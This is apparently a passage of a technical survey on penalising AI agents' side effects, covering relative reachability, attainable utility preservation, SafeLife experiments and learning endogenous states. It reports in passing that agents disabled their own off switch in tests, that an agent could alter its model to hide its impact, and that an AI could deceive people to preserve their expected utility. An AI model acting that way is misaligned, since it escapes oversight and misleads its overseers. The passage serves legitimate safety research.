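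Both versions protect the user only through the listed features. The 2018 agent knows the complete MDP, and the 2020 paper assumes that the robot receives its features in advance and that the user understands them. In the comments on the whitelisting post, TurnTrout objected that this requires a complete list of possible side effects, and asked how an agent outside a toy problem would classify a door that is slightly ajar. Saisubramanian and colleagues also say that finding representations people can understand when an agent asks them questions is largely an open problem.

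### The three methods without a variable for the vase

The room with the box and the empty vase shows how much depends on that list. Suppose *box delivered* is part of the task, so the agent may change it, while *floor dry* and *lamp on* are left as they were. As before, the straight route is quicker but breaks the vase.

| Method | Straight route, with the vase in the model | Straight route, without it |
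|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Levinstein | R = 1 | R = 0 |
| Whitelisting | Penalty for turning a vase into shards | No penalty |
| Zhang and colleagues | Forbidden unless the user permits it | Allowed, with no question |

With the vase in the model, the combination "vase intact, floor dry, lamp on" is certain if the robot stays off and impossible if it goes straight, so Armstrong and Levinstein's R is 1. Without the vase, "floor dry, lamp on" is certain either way, so R is 0. In the whitelisting agent, removing the vase means removing it from the list of objects, so the agent has no belief about it that could change. Removing only the word "vase" would do less harm, because the agent might take the vase for a jug, and breaking it would still move probability from "jug" to "shards".

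Zhang and colleagues' robot initially treats *vase intact* as unknown, so the linear program excludes the straight route and returns the slower one. The feature is relevant because the robot would go straight if it had permission, so the robot can ask whether breaking the vase is acceptable. If *vase intact* is removed from the robot's variables, the straight route changes only *box delivered*. DomPolicies finds that route at its first step and, because the route changes no unknown features, stops with an empty list of features to ask about. The robot then breaks the vase without violating its rule against changing locked or unknown features.

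If the model still includes the vase but omits the straight route's effect on it, Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty is still 0 and Zhang and colleagues' linear program still allows the route, because both use predictions. The whitelisting agent in TurnTrout's experiment instead learned from the results of its actions. It would receive the penalty once it recognised the shards, and could learn to go round after breaking one or more vases.

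Later research has also moved away from asking users only about named features. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) defines negative side effects as "immediate, undesired, unmodeled effects". Its agent learns a penalty from human feedback, as the box-pushing robot in the first section did, and chooses which type of feedback to request.

### Is "change less" simpler than "change nothing important"?

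Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal was part of a wider discussion on Arbital, a website with many explanatory articles on AI alignment. Arbital's *Low impact* describes the universe as a set of variables and calls the question of which ones matter "value-laden", because the answer depends on complicated human preferences. A list of important variables would be long, and could fail when an AI gained the ability to affect something new. The hope in the article is that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training, even if "have no bad side effects" does not.

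The entry shows why counting affected variables does not provide that core. Moving a thumb exerts a tiny gravitational force on atoms across the galaxy. An AI with a rough model would not represent this, and might keep its count low throughout training. If it later adopted a model in which every action affects everything, all actions would have the same maximum penalty, and the penalty would no longer influence its choice. Conversely, a penalty that measures the movement of atoms could drop to zero if the AI adopted a model containing only quarks.

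Arbital therefore calls for a measure of distance between outcomes that behaves sensibly in any model the AI might use. This is a much stronger requirement than changing few variables, and the fridge and particle codes showed that the number of changed variables depends on the description even when the model is complete. Such a measure could cope with a change from atoms to quarks, provided both models still represent the vase in some form. It could not detect the break if the model describes the room the same way before and after the vase breaks.

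Value judgements are also needed when the task has consequences of its own. If an AI cures cancer, people will notice that they are well and the death rate will fall, and an AI that minimised all further change might kill other people to keep the death rate constant. The entry describes the difficulty of permitting the wanted consequences without also permitting, say, a cure that replicates and consumes the biosphere. It suggests that if no general rule works, the measure could still rank a plan's impacts by size to show which ones the AI should ask its human operators about. That would help with a change the AI predicts but nobody thought to forbid.

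Three months after the whitelisting post, the September 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure* stated that "Impact isn't about a list of variables." It proposed measuring how an action affects the agent's ability to achieve other goals. This was one of two approaches from that period that measured what the agent could still reach or do instead of counting changed features.

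## 2018–2021: Penalties based on what the agent can still reach or achieve

The other approach came from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), they objected that penalties written over predefined features need a lot of human input and are unlikely to scale to varied environments. Their penalty uses only the possible states and the paths between them. An agent that breaks a vase is penalized because it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole, and nobody has to list vases as a feature.

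### Relative reachability

The *reachability* of state y from state x is

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under policy π, and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ_r = 0.9, a state two steps away has reachability 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has reachability 0. With γ_r = 1, reachability is the highest probability with which the agent can get there at all.

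A simple penalty would be one minus the reachability of the baseline state. But it takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss over every state x in the set S:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big)$$

Here s is the actual state and s′ the baseline.

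Krakovna and colleagues work through a world with two vases that the agent can break but not mend. All four states are reachable at the start. After breaking the first vase, the agent can reach only two of them, so the penalty (with γ_r = 1) is 2/4. Breaking both leaves one reachable state and a penalty of 3/4. In a larger world of this kind, the penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The penalty grows with the damage, but each vase adds half as much as the one before, so the first adds 0.5 and the eleventh less than 0.0005. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, which would bring back some of the human input they hoped to avoid.

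They also changed the baseline. Suppose an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, the vase breaks there, so the agent can collect its reward and then lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. A *stepwise inaction* baseline, which Turner had introduced, compares the present state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. To catch delayed damage, the method simulates further inaction from both states. In three small grid worlds, an agent using relative reachability with this baseline avoided all the bad behaviour the tests were designed to reveal.

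The stepwise baseline has its own problem, which Lindner and colleagues illustrate with an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and lets in a wind that will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it.

In these experiments, the agent also had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, which an agent in a real room would lack. The method tracked reachability between all pairs of states, which is impractical in anything more complex than a grid world.

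### Attainable utility preservation

Turner's method, *attainable utility preservation* or AUP, measures how well the agent could still do at other goals. The designer supplies a set of *auxiliary* reward functions, which need not include anything the designer actually wants. For auxiliary reward i, Q*ᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and pursued goal i from then on. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), the agent's reward is

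$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i^*(s,a) - Q_i^*(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

where R is the reward for the task, ∅ is doing nothing, n is the number of auxiliary rewards and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Relative reachability is roughly the case with one auxiliary goal for each state, except that it ignores gains in ability.

Penalizing gains as well as losses can change what an agent does. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable their own off switch, using the baseline in which the agent never acts. Under both reachability and attainable utility, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change did not.

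The hope behind AUP is that the abilities needed for different goals overlap. If breaking things makes many arbitrary goals harder to achieve, an agent that preserves its ability to achieve those goals should also preserve what its designer cares about.

### Renaming, merging and splitting states

Turner wanted an impact measure to be independent of representation. An agent that described the world differently but did the same things with the same effects should calculate roughly the same impact. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019) goes further and argues that impact isn't primarily about the state of the world. On this view, an event has a large impact on someone if it greatly changes their ability to get what they want. Turner asks readers to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus, first with no idea what anything is made of and then in their usual state of mind,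 and predicts that it will feel the same both times. Conversely, jumbling stars that nobody can ever reach would greatly change the state of the world but matter to no one.

Relative reachability passes part of this test. The number of variables an event changes can differ between the plain, fridge and particle codes, but all three codes describe the same 32 states under different names. The formula sums over states and doesn't depend on their names, so every action has the same penalty in all three codes.

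Merging states is different from renaming them. Suppose that the robot in the room with the vase can carry the box back, switch the lamp on and off, and wet or dry the floor, but cannot mend the vase. It can reach all 16 states from the start, but only eight after taking the straight route. Suppose also that the robot minimizes minutes + βd, where d is its relative reachability penalty with γ_r = 1. This total is 1 + β/2 for the straight route and 3 for the round route, so the robot goes round if β is above 4.

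| The model's description of the vase | States in the model | States lost by going straight | Penalty d | β needed to protect the vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole or broken | 16 | 8 | 0.5 | above 4 |
| Whole or broken, with all 16 states renamed | 16 | 8 | 0.5 | above 4 |
| Whole, or in shards in one of 100 arrangements | 808 | 8 | about 0.01 | above 202 |
| No distinction between whole and broken | 8 | 0 | 0 | no value is enough |

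When the model merges the whole vase with the broken one, the robot can reach all eight remaining states by either route, so the penalty for breaking the vase is zero.

The row with the shards shows a second way the penalty depends on the model. If the robot can push the shards into any of 100 arrangements, each arrangement adds states that it can still reach after the accident. The same eight states are lost, but they are a much smaller share of the total. If a designer chose β = 10 for the 16-state model and then added the shard arrangements to it, the robot would break the vase.

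Turner thought any description would do if it could represent what you care about, but conceded in a footnote that it can't be ridiculous, for instance by treating everything as a single state. The merged model of the room isn't ridiculous, since its eight states are enough to plan every delivery. It fails Turner's condition only because somebody cares about the vase.

### Goals that cannot refer to the vase

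Whether breaking the vase changes attainable utility depends on the auxiliary goals as well as the states. In their early work on small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues generated these goals at random. Suppose each of the room's 16 states gets a random score between 0 and 1, and the robot can go to the best state within reach and stay there. With all 16 states within reach, the expected best score is 16/17, or about 0.94. Breaking the vase leaves only eight within reach, which lowers the expected best score to 8/9, or about 0.89. The robot's attainable score falls by about 0.05 on average, even though nobody designed a goal about vases.

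In the merged model, a random goal can assign scores only to the eight remaining states. Both routes leave all eight reachable, so the break doesn't change any score the agent can attain. Adding more random goals doesn't help, because each one scores the same eight states.

A goal can also depend on the vase even if its definition doesn't include it. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for watering a plant, discounted by 0.9 per minute. Watering takes the robot two minutes with the vase and six with a small cup, so breaking the vase reduces the attainable reward from 0.81 to 0.53. AUP would penalise this even though the goal is defined only in terms of the plant, which is an advantage over a list of features. But the robot has to predict that watering will take longer after the straight route, and a model that merges the intact vase with the broken one gives the same prediction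 after either route.

AUP also fails when the model includes the vase but every auxiliary goal concerns only the box and the lamp. If the vase is useless for both, breaking it changes none of the attainable rewards, so AUP does not penalise it. Both AUP and the reachability measure fail if the model omits the action's influence on the vase, because the planner then predicts that the vase will survive and calculates no loss of reachability or attainable utility.

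### SafeLife: an auxiliary goal learned from images

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP in SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours. SafeLife's randomly generated levels have billions of possible states, whereas the earlier grid worlds had dozens. The agent earned rewards for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. The levels contained fragile green patterns, which did not affect the reward. The side-effect score measured how much the green cells at the end differed from how they would have developed without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically added about 4 to the score.

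Random scores for individual states were impractical in a game this large, so Turner and colleagues produced one auxiliary reward as follows:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps while they saved images of the screen.
2. They shrank each image and converted it from colour to brightness values.
3. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it, to reduce each image to a single number. This number became the auxiliary reward.
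4. For a million steps, they trained another network to estimate how much of this reward the agent could collect after each action.
5. They fixed that network and trained a new agent on the game's reward minus the AUP penalty for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The auxiliary goal was therefore to make the screen produce a high number, and nobody chose what that number would represent.

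They compared five conditions. They ran PPO and DQN, two standard learning algorithms, without a penalty. AUP used the procedure above, and AUP-proj replaced the autoencoder with a random weighting of the shrunken image. Naive used a penalty for roughly the number of cells that differed from the start of the level, much like the counts of changed features in earlier proposals.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | Naive compared with AUP |
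|---|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | higher | also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same | far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's | usually no reward at all |

AUP-proj roughly halved PPO's side effects in the last task but made little difference in the others. Naive's low side-effect scores are less impressive than they look because the levels in the first three tasks were static, so a count of changed cells came close to the side-effect score. When cells appeared at random, Naive penalised the agent for changes it hadn't made, and the agent wandered erratically.

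Nobody told the AUP agent that green cells mattered, and even its auxiliary reward came from images without colour. This is good evidence that a penalty can protect something its designer never named. It isn't evidence about missing variables, because all the other learning used the game's internal state, in which green cells are explicit. The agent could already distinguish an intact green pattern from a destroyed one and lacked only an incentive to preserve it. Testing for a missing variable would also require removing that distinction from the agent's input.

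It is also unclear why a single arbitrary goal worked. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers the attainable reward for most goals, so almost any goal should work. That fits the result for one goal, but agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did surprisingly badly, even though more goals had helped in the small grid worlds. AUP sometimes learned faster than PPO, so the penalty may also have helped the agents learn the task. In the main comparison, the researchers tested agents on the levels they had trained on, and results varied between sets of levels. In a further test with a new level every episode, an AUP agent whose autoencoder kept 16 numbers still showed potential to reduce side effects without losing reward. If the penalty's final weight was too high, the agent stopped moving.

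### Do these measures avoid the choice of variables?

The researcher John Wentworth objected in a comment on TurnTrout's post that a utility function applies to variables in an agent's model of the world, which need not correspond to anything real. Some people believe in ghosts and care whether the ghosts are happy. An AI could preserve such a person's *expected* utility by deceiving them, but it is unclear what preserving the ghosts' actual happiness would mean. The vase poses the reverse problem because it is real but has no variable in the robot's model, so the robot can break it while preserving every utility the model can express.

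Turner agreed that the formal theory was not ready to serve as an explicit objective. AUP was meant to get around this by penalising an AI for catastrophically disempowering people, without requiring it to work out what they want. Another commenter, riceissa, doubted that an AI could judge its impact on people without a detailed understanding of their values and the concepts they use. Matthew Barnett replied by citing the AUP paper's finding that the method tends to preserve the agent's ability to pursue the correct goal even when that goal isn't in the auxiliary set. This answers the worry about slightly wrong goals, but it doesn't help when the model's states are too coarse to express the correct goal.

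In a later online discussion, a critic asked how an agent could compare running over a person, some pigeons or some cats by counting lost options, without any built-in knowledge of what these things are. Turner distinguished two purposes for an impact measure. He said that a clean solution to preventing an AI from seizing power, if one exists, would not need such "semantic structure", but that fully preventing ordinary side effects would require it, because some depend on human values and others happen too far from the agent to reduce its options. His example was a vase on the other side of the planet, which would never appear in the agent's calculations of attainable value. That is true if the auxiliary goals depend on what the agent can observe or use. If the goals were random and defined over complete states of the world, even a distant vase would count, but no agent has a list of those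 states.

This claim is narrower and easier to defend than a demand for a measure that works under any representation. An AI that seizes power changes its ability to achieve nearly every goal, and that change would show up in many different models. A single vase may matter to only a few goals, or to none of the agent's own.

Lindner and colleagues accepted that attainable utility can distinguish good effects from bad ones, but only with suitable value functions, and they considered how to choose these an open problem. They also pointed out that an advanced system might benefit from changing its own features to improve its predictions. The designer would then lose control over how finely the system describes the world. In the shards example, such a change reduced the penalty for the same accident by a factor of about 50.

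In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) consider an assistant that starts with an imperfect goal and later learns the true one from a person. They prove that the assistant does best by balancing the reward it expects now against its ability to pursue the goals it might be given, which provides a principled reason to preserve options. But they explicitly assume that both the person and the assistant observe the full state, and that the person communicates the true goal as a score for each state. If the states don't include the vase's condition, the person can't tell the assistant to keep it whole.

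Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, treated the agent's model as a separate problem from the choice of baseline and the measure of impact. The agent uses an imperfect model to compute both the baseline and how far its actions deviate from that baseline. If the model changes as the agent learns, "low impact" may no longer match what people mean by it. The agent also has an incentive to alter its model so that its actions appear to have little impact. Naiff and Goel considered these problems as important as choosing the baseline and the impact measure, but found the literature on them lacking.

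### Work since 2024

Researchers still use the core of these methods. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline and averages the harm an action does to several value functions. The bigger changes are in what the agent can observe and who supplies the auxiliary goals.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to an agent that can't observe the whole state. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state and is penalised for changes in the *expected* value of its auxiliary utilities. Suppose one of these utilities is 1 if a vase is whole and 0 otherwise. If the agent is certain the vase is whole before a trip and thinks there is a 60% chance it is whole afterwards, the expected value falls by 0.4. The agent can therefore be penalised for damage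 it never sees. The auxiliary utilities are still functions of a given set of states, so this method handles uncertainty about the vase's condition but doesn't help an agent whose states leave the vase out.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the attainable rewards with scores from separate overseers, which can be smaller language models, and adjust the penalty's weight after observed failures. An overseer might detect damage that the agent's own model has no variable for, and so could provide the outside warning the agent needs.

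Two later papers criticize these methods more generally. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that measures of reachability and attainable utility apply only to fairly simple environments, such as grid worlds, because the agent has to observe the state. SafeLife is somewhat more complex, but its agent still has to observe the state. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that these methods protect the agent's own future options, but a person may need the vase for flowers even if the robot has no use for it.

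According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating finished systems. One such evaluation, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), tests agents on email, calendar and ticket tasks and compares every change they make with a list of authorised changes. This is practical in a simulated office, where the software records each change, but there is no such record to check when a robot carries a box past a vase.

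## 2017–2026: Learning which part of the world the agent controls

Every penalty so far relied on states that somebody supplied, as a list of features, a grid or a game's internal record. A robot with a camera has only images and must learn from them which states to plan over. Most of an image is irrelevant to any plan. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a 1993 video game whose 2019 remake plays much the same but takes up 5.8 gigabytes instead of 8 megabytes. A learner that tries to reproduce the whole image uses most of its capacity on the graphics.

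Researchers have therefore trained learners to keep the *endogenous* state, which is the part of the world that the agent's actions can influence, and to drop the rest, the *exogenous* state. This criterion seems right for side effects, which are changes caused by the agent's actions. How well it works depends on how the learner determines what the actions influence.

### Predicting the action from two images

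An *inverse dynamics* model takes the observations before and after an action and predicts which action the agent took. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and co-authors used this task to train an encoder, a network that reduces an image to a short list of numbers called an embedding. A second network, a *forward model* like an ordinary world model, predicted the next embedding, and the agent received a curiosity bonus when that prediction was poor. Passing clouds don't help to identify the agent's action, so nothing in this training pushed the encoder to record them.

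Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* that such an encoder can also drop things the agent does control. The room with the vase can illustrate this if its floor is four squares in a two-by-two block. The robot starts in square S, the delivery point D is directly ahead, and the vase stands on the line between them. Each minute the robot either moves to a neighbouring square or waits. The straight route is one move forward, and the round route is left, forward, right.

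The robot's position before and after any single minute is enough to identify its action. If it was in S and is now in D, it moved forward. Knowing that the vase broke on the way doesn't help identify the action, so an encoder that records only the position predicts every action perfectly. Its embedding is the same whether or not the robot breaks the vase.

### Removing the part the agent cannot influence

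Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, started from a different problem. An agent that tunes a mobile phone network earns less reward when many customers are online, whatever it does. It needs many trials to average out these swings before it can tell whether an action helped. With s for the endogenous state and ξ for the exogenous state, they require that

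$$P(s', \xi' \mid s, \xi, a) = P(\xi' \mid \xi)\; P(s' \mid s, \xi, a)$$

The action a does not appear in the first factor, so it cannot influence ξ. But ξ appears in the second factor, so customers can still influence the network. If the reward is the sum of an exogenous part and an endogenous part, any policy that is optimal for the endogenous part is optimal for the whole problem, so the agent can ignore the exogenous part.

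When nobody knows the split, their algorithms look for the largest exogenous part of the state that the data allow. They accept a candidate if its next value, given its present value, has almost no correlation with the action or the rest of the state. They then fit a regression that predicts the reward from the exogenous state, subtract that prediction from the reward, and train the agent on the remainder. In a simulator built from five days of data on 105 network cells, agents trained this way converged in 165 steps. An agent trained on the full reward had made 73% of the improvement by then and needed another 90 steps for the rest.

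The threshold for "almost no correlation" was 0.05 in their experiments, and for a single pair of variables the score is a squared correlation. Suppose the robot takes the straight route on half its trips, the vase breaks on a fraction q of those, and somebody replaces it each time. The squared correlation between the route and a broken vase is then

$$\frac{q}{2-q}$$

At q = 0.01 this is 0.005, a tenth of the threshold. Tested on its own, the vase would count as exogenous for any q below about 0.095. Dietterich and colleagues don't discuss such a case, but if the designer had included a penalty for broken vases in the reward, the regression in their procedure could then attribute the penalty to the exogenous state and subtract it, which would be worse than overlooking the vase.

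Later theory has strengthened the case for using such splits. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that any discrete MDP with finitely many possible rewards can be rewritten as one with an exogenous part. For example, a modeller can treat chance as an outside coin flip, so that the route and the coin together determine whether the vase breaks. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) proves that when part of the state is exogenous, the main terms in the bound on the reward an agent loses while learning depend only on the size of that part.

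### The exogenous block MDP

Efroni and colleagues wanted an agent that could skip the exogenous state altogether, so they made a stricter assumption. Their example is an agent that walks through a park past a pond. Its position is endogenous, and the ducks, the ripples and the changing light are exogenous. In an *exogenous block MDP*,

$$P(s', \xi' \mid s, \xi, a) = P(\xi' \mid \xi)\; P(s' \mid s, a)$$

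so the exogenous state no longer influences the endogenous one. The two also start out independent. "Block" refers to a further assumption that each observation can come from only one combination of s and ξ, so a single image contains enough information to recover both. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) uses the same framework to study agents that learn from video.

The part the agent discards is therefore assumed to be both unaffected by its actions and irrelevant to its task. A duck meets both conditions. A vase that the robot can break meets only the second, so it belongs to the endogenous state even if no reward depends on it. This is an advantage over models that discard whatever does not affect reward. If an encoder recovered the endogenous state exactly, a planner could detect every change its available actions can cause.

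Efroni and colleagues gave an algorithm with a guarantee for nearly deterministic worlds. It tries many sequences of actions and trains a classifier to predict which sequence led to each observation. When the classifier can't distinguish two sequences, the algorithm treats them as reaching the same endogenous state and deletes one. The agent has to restart from nearly the same state each time, which Lamb and colleagues considered impractical for most real problems.

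### A six-state cycle

Predicting single actions can fail even without distractions. Lamb and colleagues give an example with six states in a ring, where one action moves the agent forward and the other moves it back. An encoder merges each state with the one opposite, so 1 and 4 become A, 2 and 5 become B, and 3 and 6 become C.

| True moves | Moves after merging | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1→2, 4→5 | A→B | forward |
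| 2→3, 5→6 | B→C | forward |
| 3→4, 6→1 | C→A | forward |
| 2→1, 5→4 | B→A | back |
| 3→2, 6→5 | C→B | back |
| 4→3, 1→6 | A→C | back |

Each row has a different pair of merged states, so the inverse model identifies every action with zero error. The merged model also correctly predicts transitions between its own three states, since moving forward always leads from A to B, B to C and C to A.

Lamb and colleagues don't discuss side effects, but the example applies to them directly. Suppose the ring is a dial on a gas tap that is closed at 1 and fully open at 4. An agent that turns the dial three clicks forward has opened the tap. Its model predicts that the dial will return to A, where it began, so a penalty on differences from the starting state is zero at any weight. This happens even though the agent caused the change and its model was trained specifically to keep what its actions control.

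### AC-State: predicting the first of several actions

Lamb and colleagues' algorithm, AC-State, extends the prediction over several steps. It takes an observation o at time t and another k steps later, and predicts the *first* action the agent took in between. For an encoder f, the loss is

$$-\log P\big(a_t \mid f(o_t),\, f(o_{t+k});\, k\big)$$

averaged over values of k from 1 up to a maximum K. An encoder that copied the whole image would do as well as any other, so AC-State chooses the encoder with the fewest distinct outputs among those with the lowest loss. In practice, Lamb and colleagues approximate this by limiting how much information passes through the network and forcing its output into a fixed set of codes.

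Predicting the robot's first action from two states further apart in time can make the encoder keep information about the vase. Suppose the robot is in S with a whole vase and is in D three minutes later. Seven sequences of actions fit these positions. One is the round route, which begins with a move left and leaves the vase whole. The other six cross the line between S and D and break the vase, and only one of them begins with a move left. Whether the vase is broken at the end therefore helps to predict the first action, so an encoder that drops this information has a higher loss.

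Lamb and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, no encoder coarser than the true endogenous state can achieve the lowest loss. The proof has several conditions:

- The world is an exogenous block MDP with finitely many endogenous states, and these change deterministically.
- The agent can get from any endogenous state to any other within D steps, and K is at least D.
- The agent's behaviour during training doesn't depend on the exogenous state, and it tries every action in every endogenous state.

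A random policy satisfies the last condition if it runs for long enough. Lamb and colleagues note that the second condition excludes "irreversible changes", such as a robot getting permanently stuck or damaged. It therefore also excludes breaking a vase that the robot cannot mend.

The exclusion matters in practice because a robot that moves at random through the four squares will usually break the vase within minutes. In one long run, almost every pair of observations shows a broken vase at both times, which doesn't help infer the first action. As the run gets longer, the advantage of recording the vase shrinks towards zero, and the preference for small encoders favours dropping it. If every training run began with a new vase, the advantage would remain, though the theorem still wouldn't apply. The theorem would apply if the robot could also mend the vase, and the encoder would then have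 to distinguish a whole vase from a broken one.

### A robot arm and nine mazes

In their main physical experiment, Lamb and colleagues moved a robot arm at random between nine positions for six hours and took 14,000 pictures. A television, flashing lights and drinking-bird toys provided distractions. They checked how often they could read the arm's true position from the learned state, and how much the learned transitions differed from the true ones.

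| Method | Position correct | Error in transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Compress and reconstruct the image | 20.8% | 82.2% |
| Predict the next image | 21.3% | 76.4% |
| One-step inverse model | 86.8% | 16.6% |
| AC-State | 99.8% | 0.5% |

The one-step model's error came from merging three positions in the middle row, as the theory predicts. The images that the researchers reconstructed from AC-State's codes showed the arm in the right place and a blank television.

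In a second experiment, the agent saw nine mazes at once but controlled only one, while other agents moved at random in the rest. Some actions sent the agent back to its starting square. AC-State chose rarely visited states as goals, and within 25,000 steps it reached all 68 squares and learned the transitions without error. The three baselines reached 20 to 25 squares.

With only 50 codes for the 68 squares, AC-State had to merge some squares, and its transition error rose to 25.4%. Removing the error took 80 codes. A designer who doesn't know how many endogenous states there are could therefore cause mergers by choosing too few codes.

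### Two flaws, and a forward loss

Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found two errors in the guarantee, both in how the proof separates a pair of states. The proof uses a third state from which the agent can reach both in the same number of steps. When that number is as small as possible, the two destinations require different first actions, so predicting the first action requires telling them apart. Lamb and colleagues assumed that this smallest number is never more than D.

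Levine and colleagues give a counterexample with four states. In state a, one action leads to b and the other to d. From b the agent goes to c, and from either c or d it returns to a, whatever it does. Any state can be reached from any other within three steps, so AC-State should work with K = 3. But the only state that offers a choice is a, and the states the agent can reach from there are:

| Steps after a | Possible states |
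|---|---|
| 1 | b, d |
| 2 | a, c |
| 3 | a, b, d |
| 4 | a, b, c, d |

The states c and d first appear in the same row at the fourth step, so AC-State with K = 3 merges them, even though the agent can choose which of the two it will be in after four steps. Levine and colleagues prove that if two states can be reached from the same starting point in the same number of steps, however many, then K = 2D² + D is always enough to separate them. Here that is 21 steps. They also construct worlds where the necessary K grows with the square of D.

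The other flaw arises when the dynamics are *periodic*, meaning the agent can return to a state only at multiples of some fixed number of steps. For example, one action might lead from the start through L1 and L2 and back, and the other through R1 and R2 and back, so that every round trip takes three steps. To predict the first action, a model needs only the agent's loop, because k already determines how far round the agent is. AC-State therefore merges L1 with L2 and R1 with R2, however large K is. The merged states are useless for planning, because the next step from either one sometimes leads to the start and sometimes doesn't.

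Their repair, called ACDF, uses the larger K and adds a second loss for predicting the next code from the present code and the action:

$$-\log P\big(f(o_{t+1}) \mid f(o_t),\, a_t\big)$$

An encoder that merges L1 with L2 can't predict whether the next state is the start, so it has a higher loss than an encoder that separates them. Levine and colleagues prove that, given suitable data, any encoder with the lowest combined loss is a correct endogenous encoder. On image-based mazes like those of Lamb and colleagues, AC-State and ACDF both succeeded in all 20 training runs. On a periodic version of the mazes, AC-State succeeded in one run of 20 and ACDF in 19.

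They describe AC-State's failures as "edge cases". If the agent can stay put in even one state, the dynamics are not periodic and K = D should be enough. For example, if the dial on the gas tap had a "wait" action, an agent starting at 1 could reach 2 in two steps by waiting once and moving forward once, or reach 5 by moving back twice. These routes require different first actions, so a two-step loss separates 2 from 5. By symmetry, it also separates the other opposite pairs.

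Without a "wait" action, the dial is periodic and neither algorithm separates opposite positions. A click in either direction moves the dial from an odd position to an even one or from even to odd. Whether the position is odd or even therefore depends only on the starting point and the number of clicks, so it meets the definition of an exogenous state. The three merged states predict one another perfectly, so they also satisfy the forward loss. Neither paper applies a penalty to this case, but the choice of baseline matters. After three clicks the dial can be only at 2, 4 or 6, which belong to B, A and C, so the model distinguishes all the outcomes possible at that point. It misses the change only if the penalty compares the open tap with the starting state, when the tap was closed.

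Levine and colleagues also show that the smallest endogenous state isn't always unique. Suppose the agent can keep or switch one bit, while a second bit follows a fixed course that the agent cannot influence. An encoder can store either the first bit or whether the two bits match, and both encodings pass every test. If the second bit flips at every step, the stored match changes when the agent keeps its bit and stays the same when the agent switches it. Counting changes in this code would therefore penalize the agent for leaving its bit alone. As with the fridge code, the encoding loses no information about the action, but persistence applies to the wrong variable.

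### Inverse dynamics in current world models

The guarantees cover finite, deterministic worlds, but recent world models use continuous embeddings. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) train an encoder and a forward model together, and say that none of the theorems transfers to their setting. There, an encoder can make prediction trivially easy by giving every image the same embedding. The forward model is then always right, because the embedding never changes. This happened when they trained on images of a single moving dot with the forward loss alone.

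They prevented it by adding a one-step inverse loss, since an action can't be inferred from two identical embeddings. The encoder then recovered the dot's two coordinates. When a second dot moved at random, the encoder left it out. On a simulated task of moving a cube, planning with the learned model succeeded in 84% of trials, compared with 59% for a method that spreads out the embeddings without using actions. The two methods performed about equally on three two-dimensional tasks.

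Objects that the agent moves indirectly are a better test for side effects, and the results for these were mixed. In a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, a small network could explain 88% of the variation in the block's orientation from embeddings learned with the inverse loss, compared with 99% without it. For the position of the cube, both figures were above 99%. The inverse loss rewards the encoder for capturing evidence about the action, and a pushed block may add little evidence beyond the pusher's own position.

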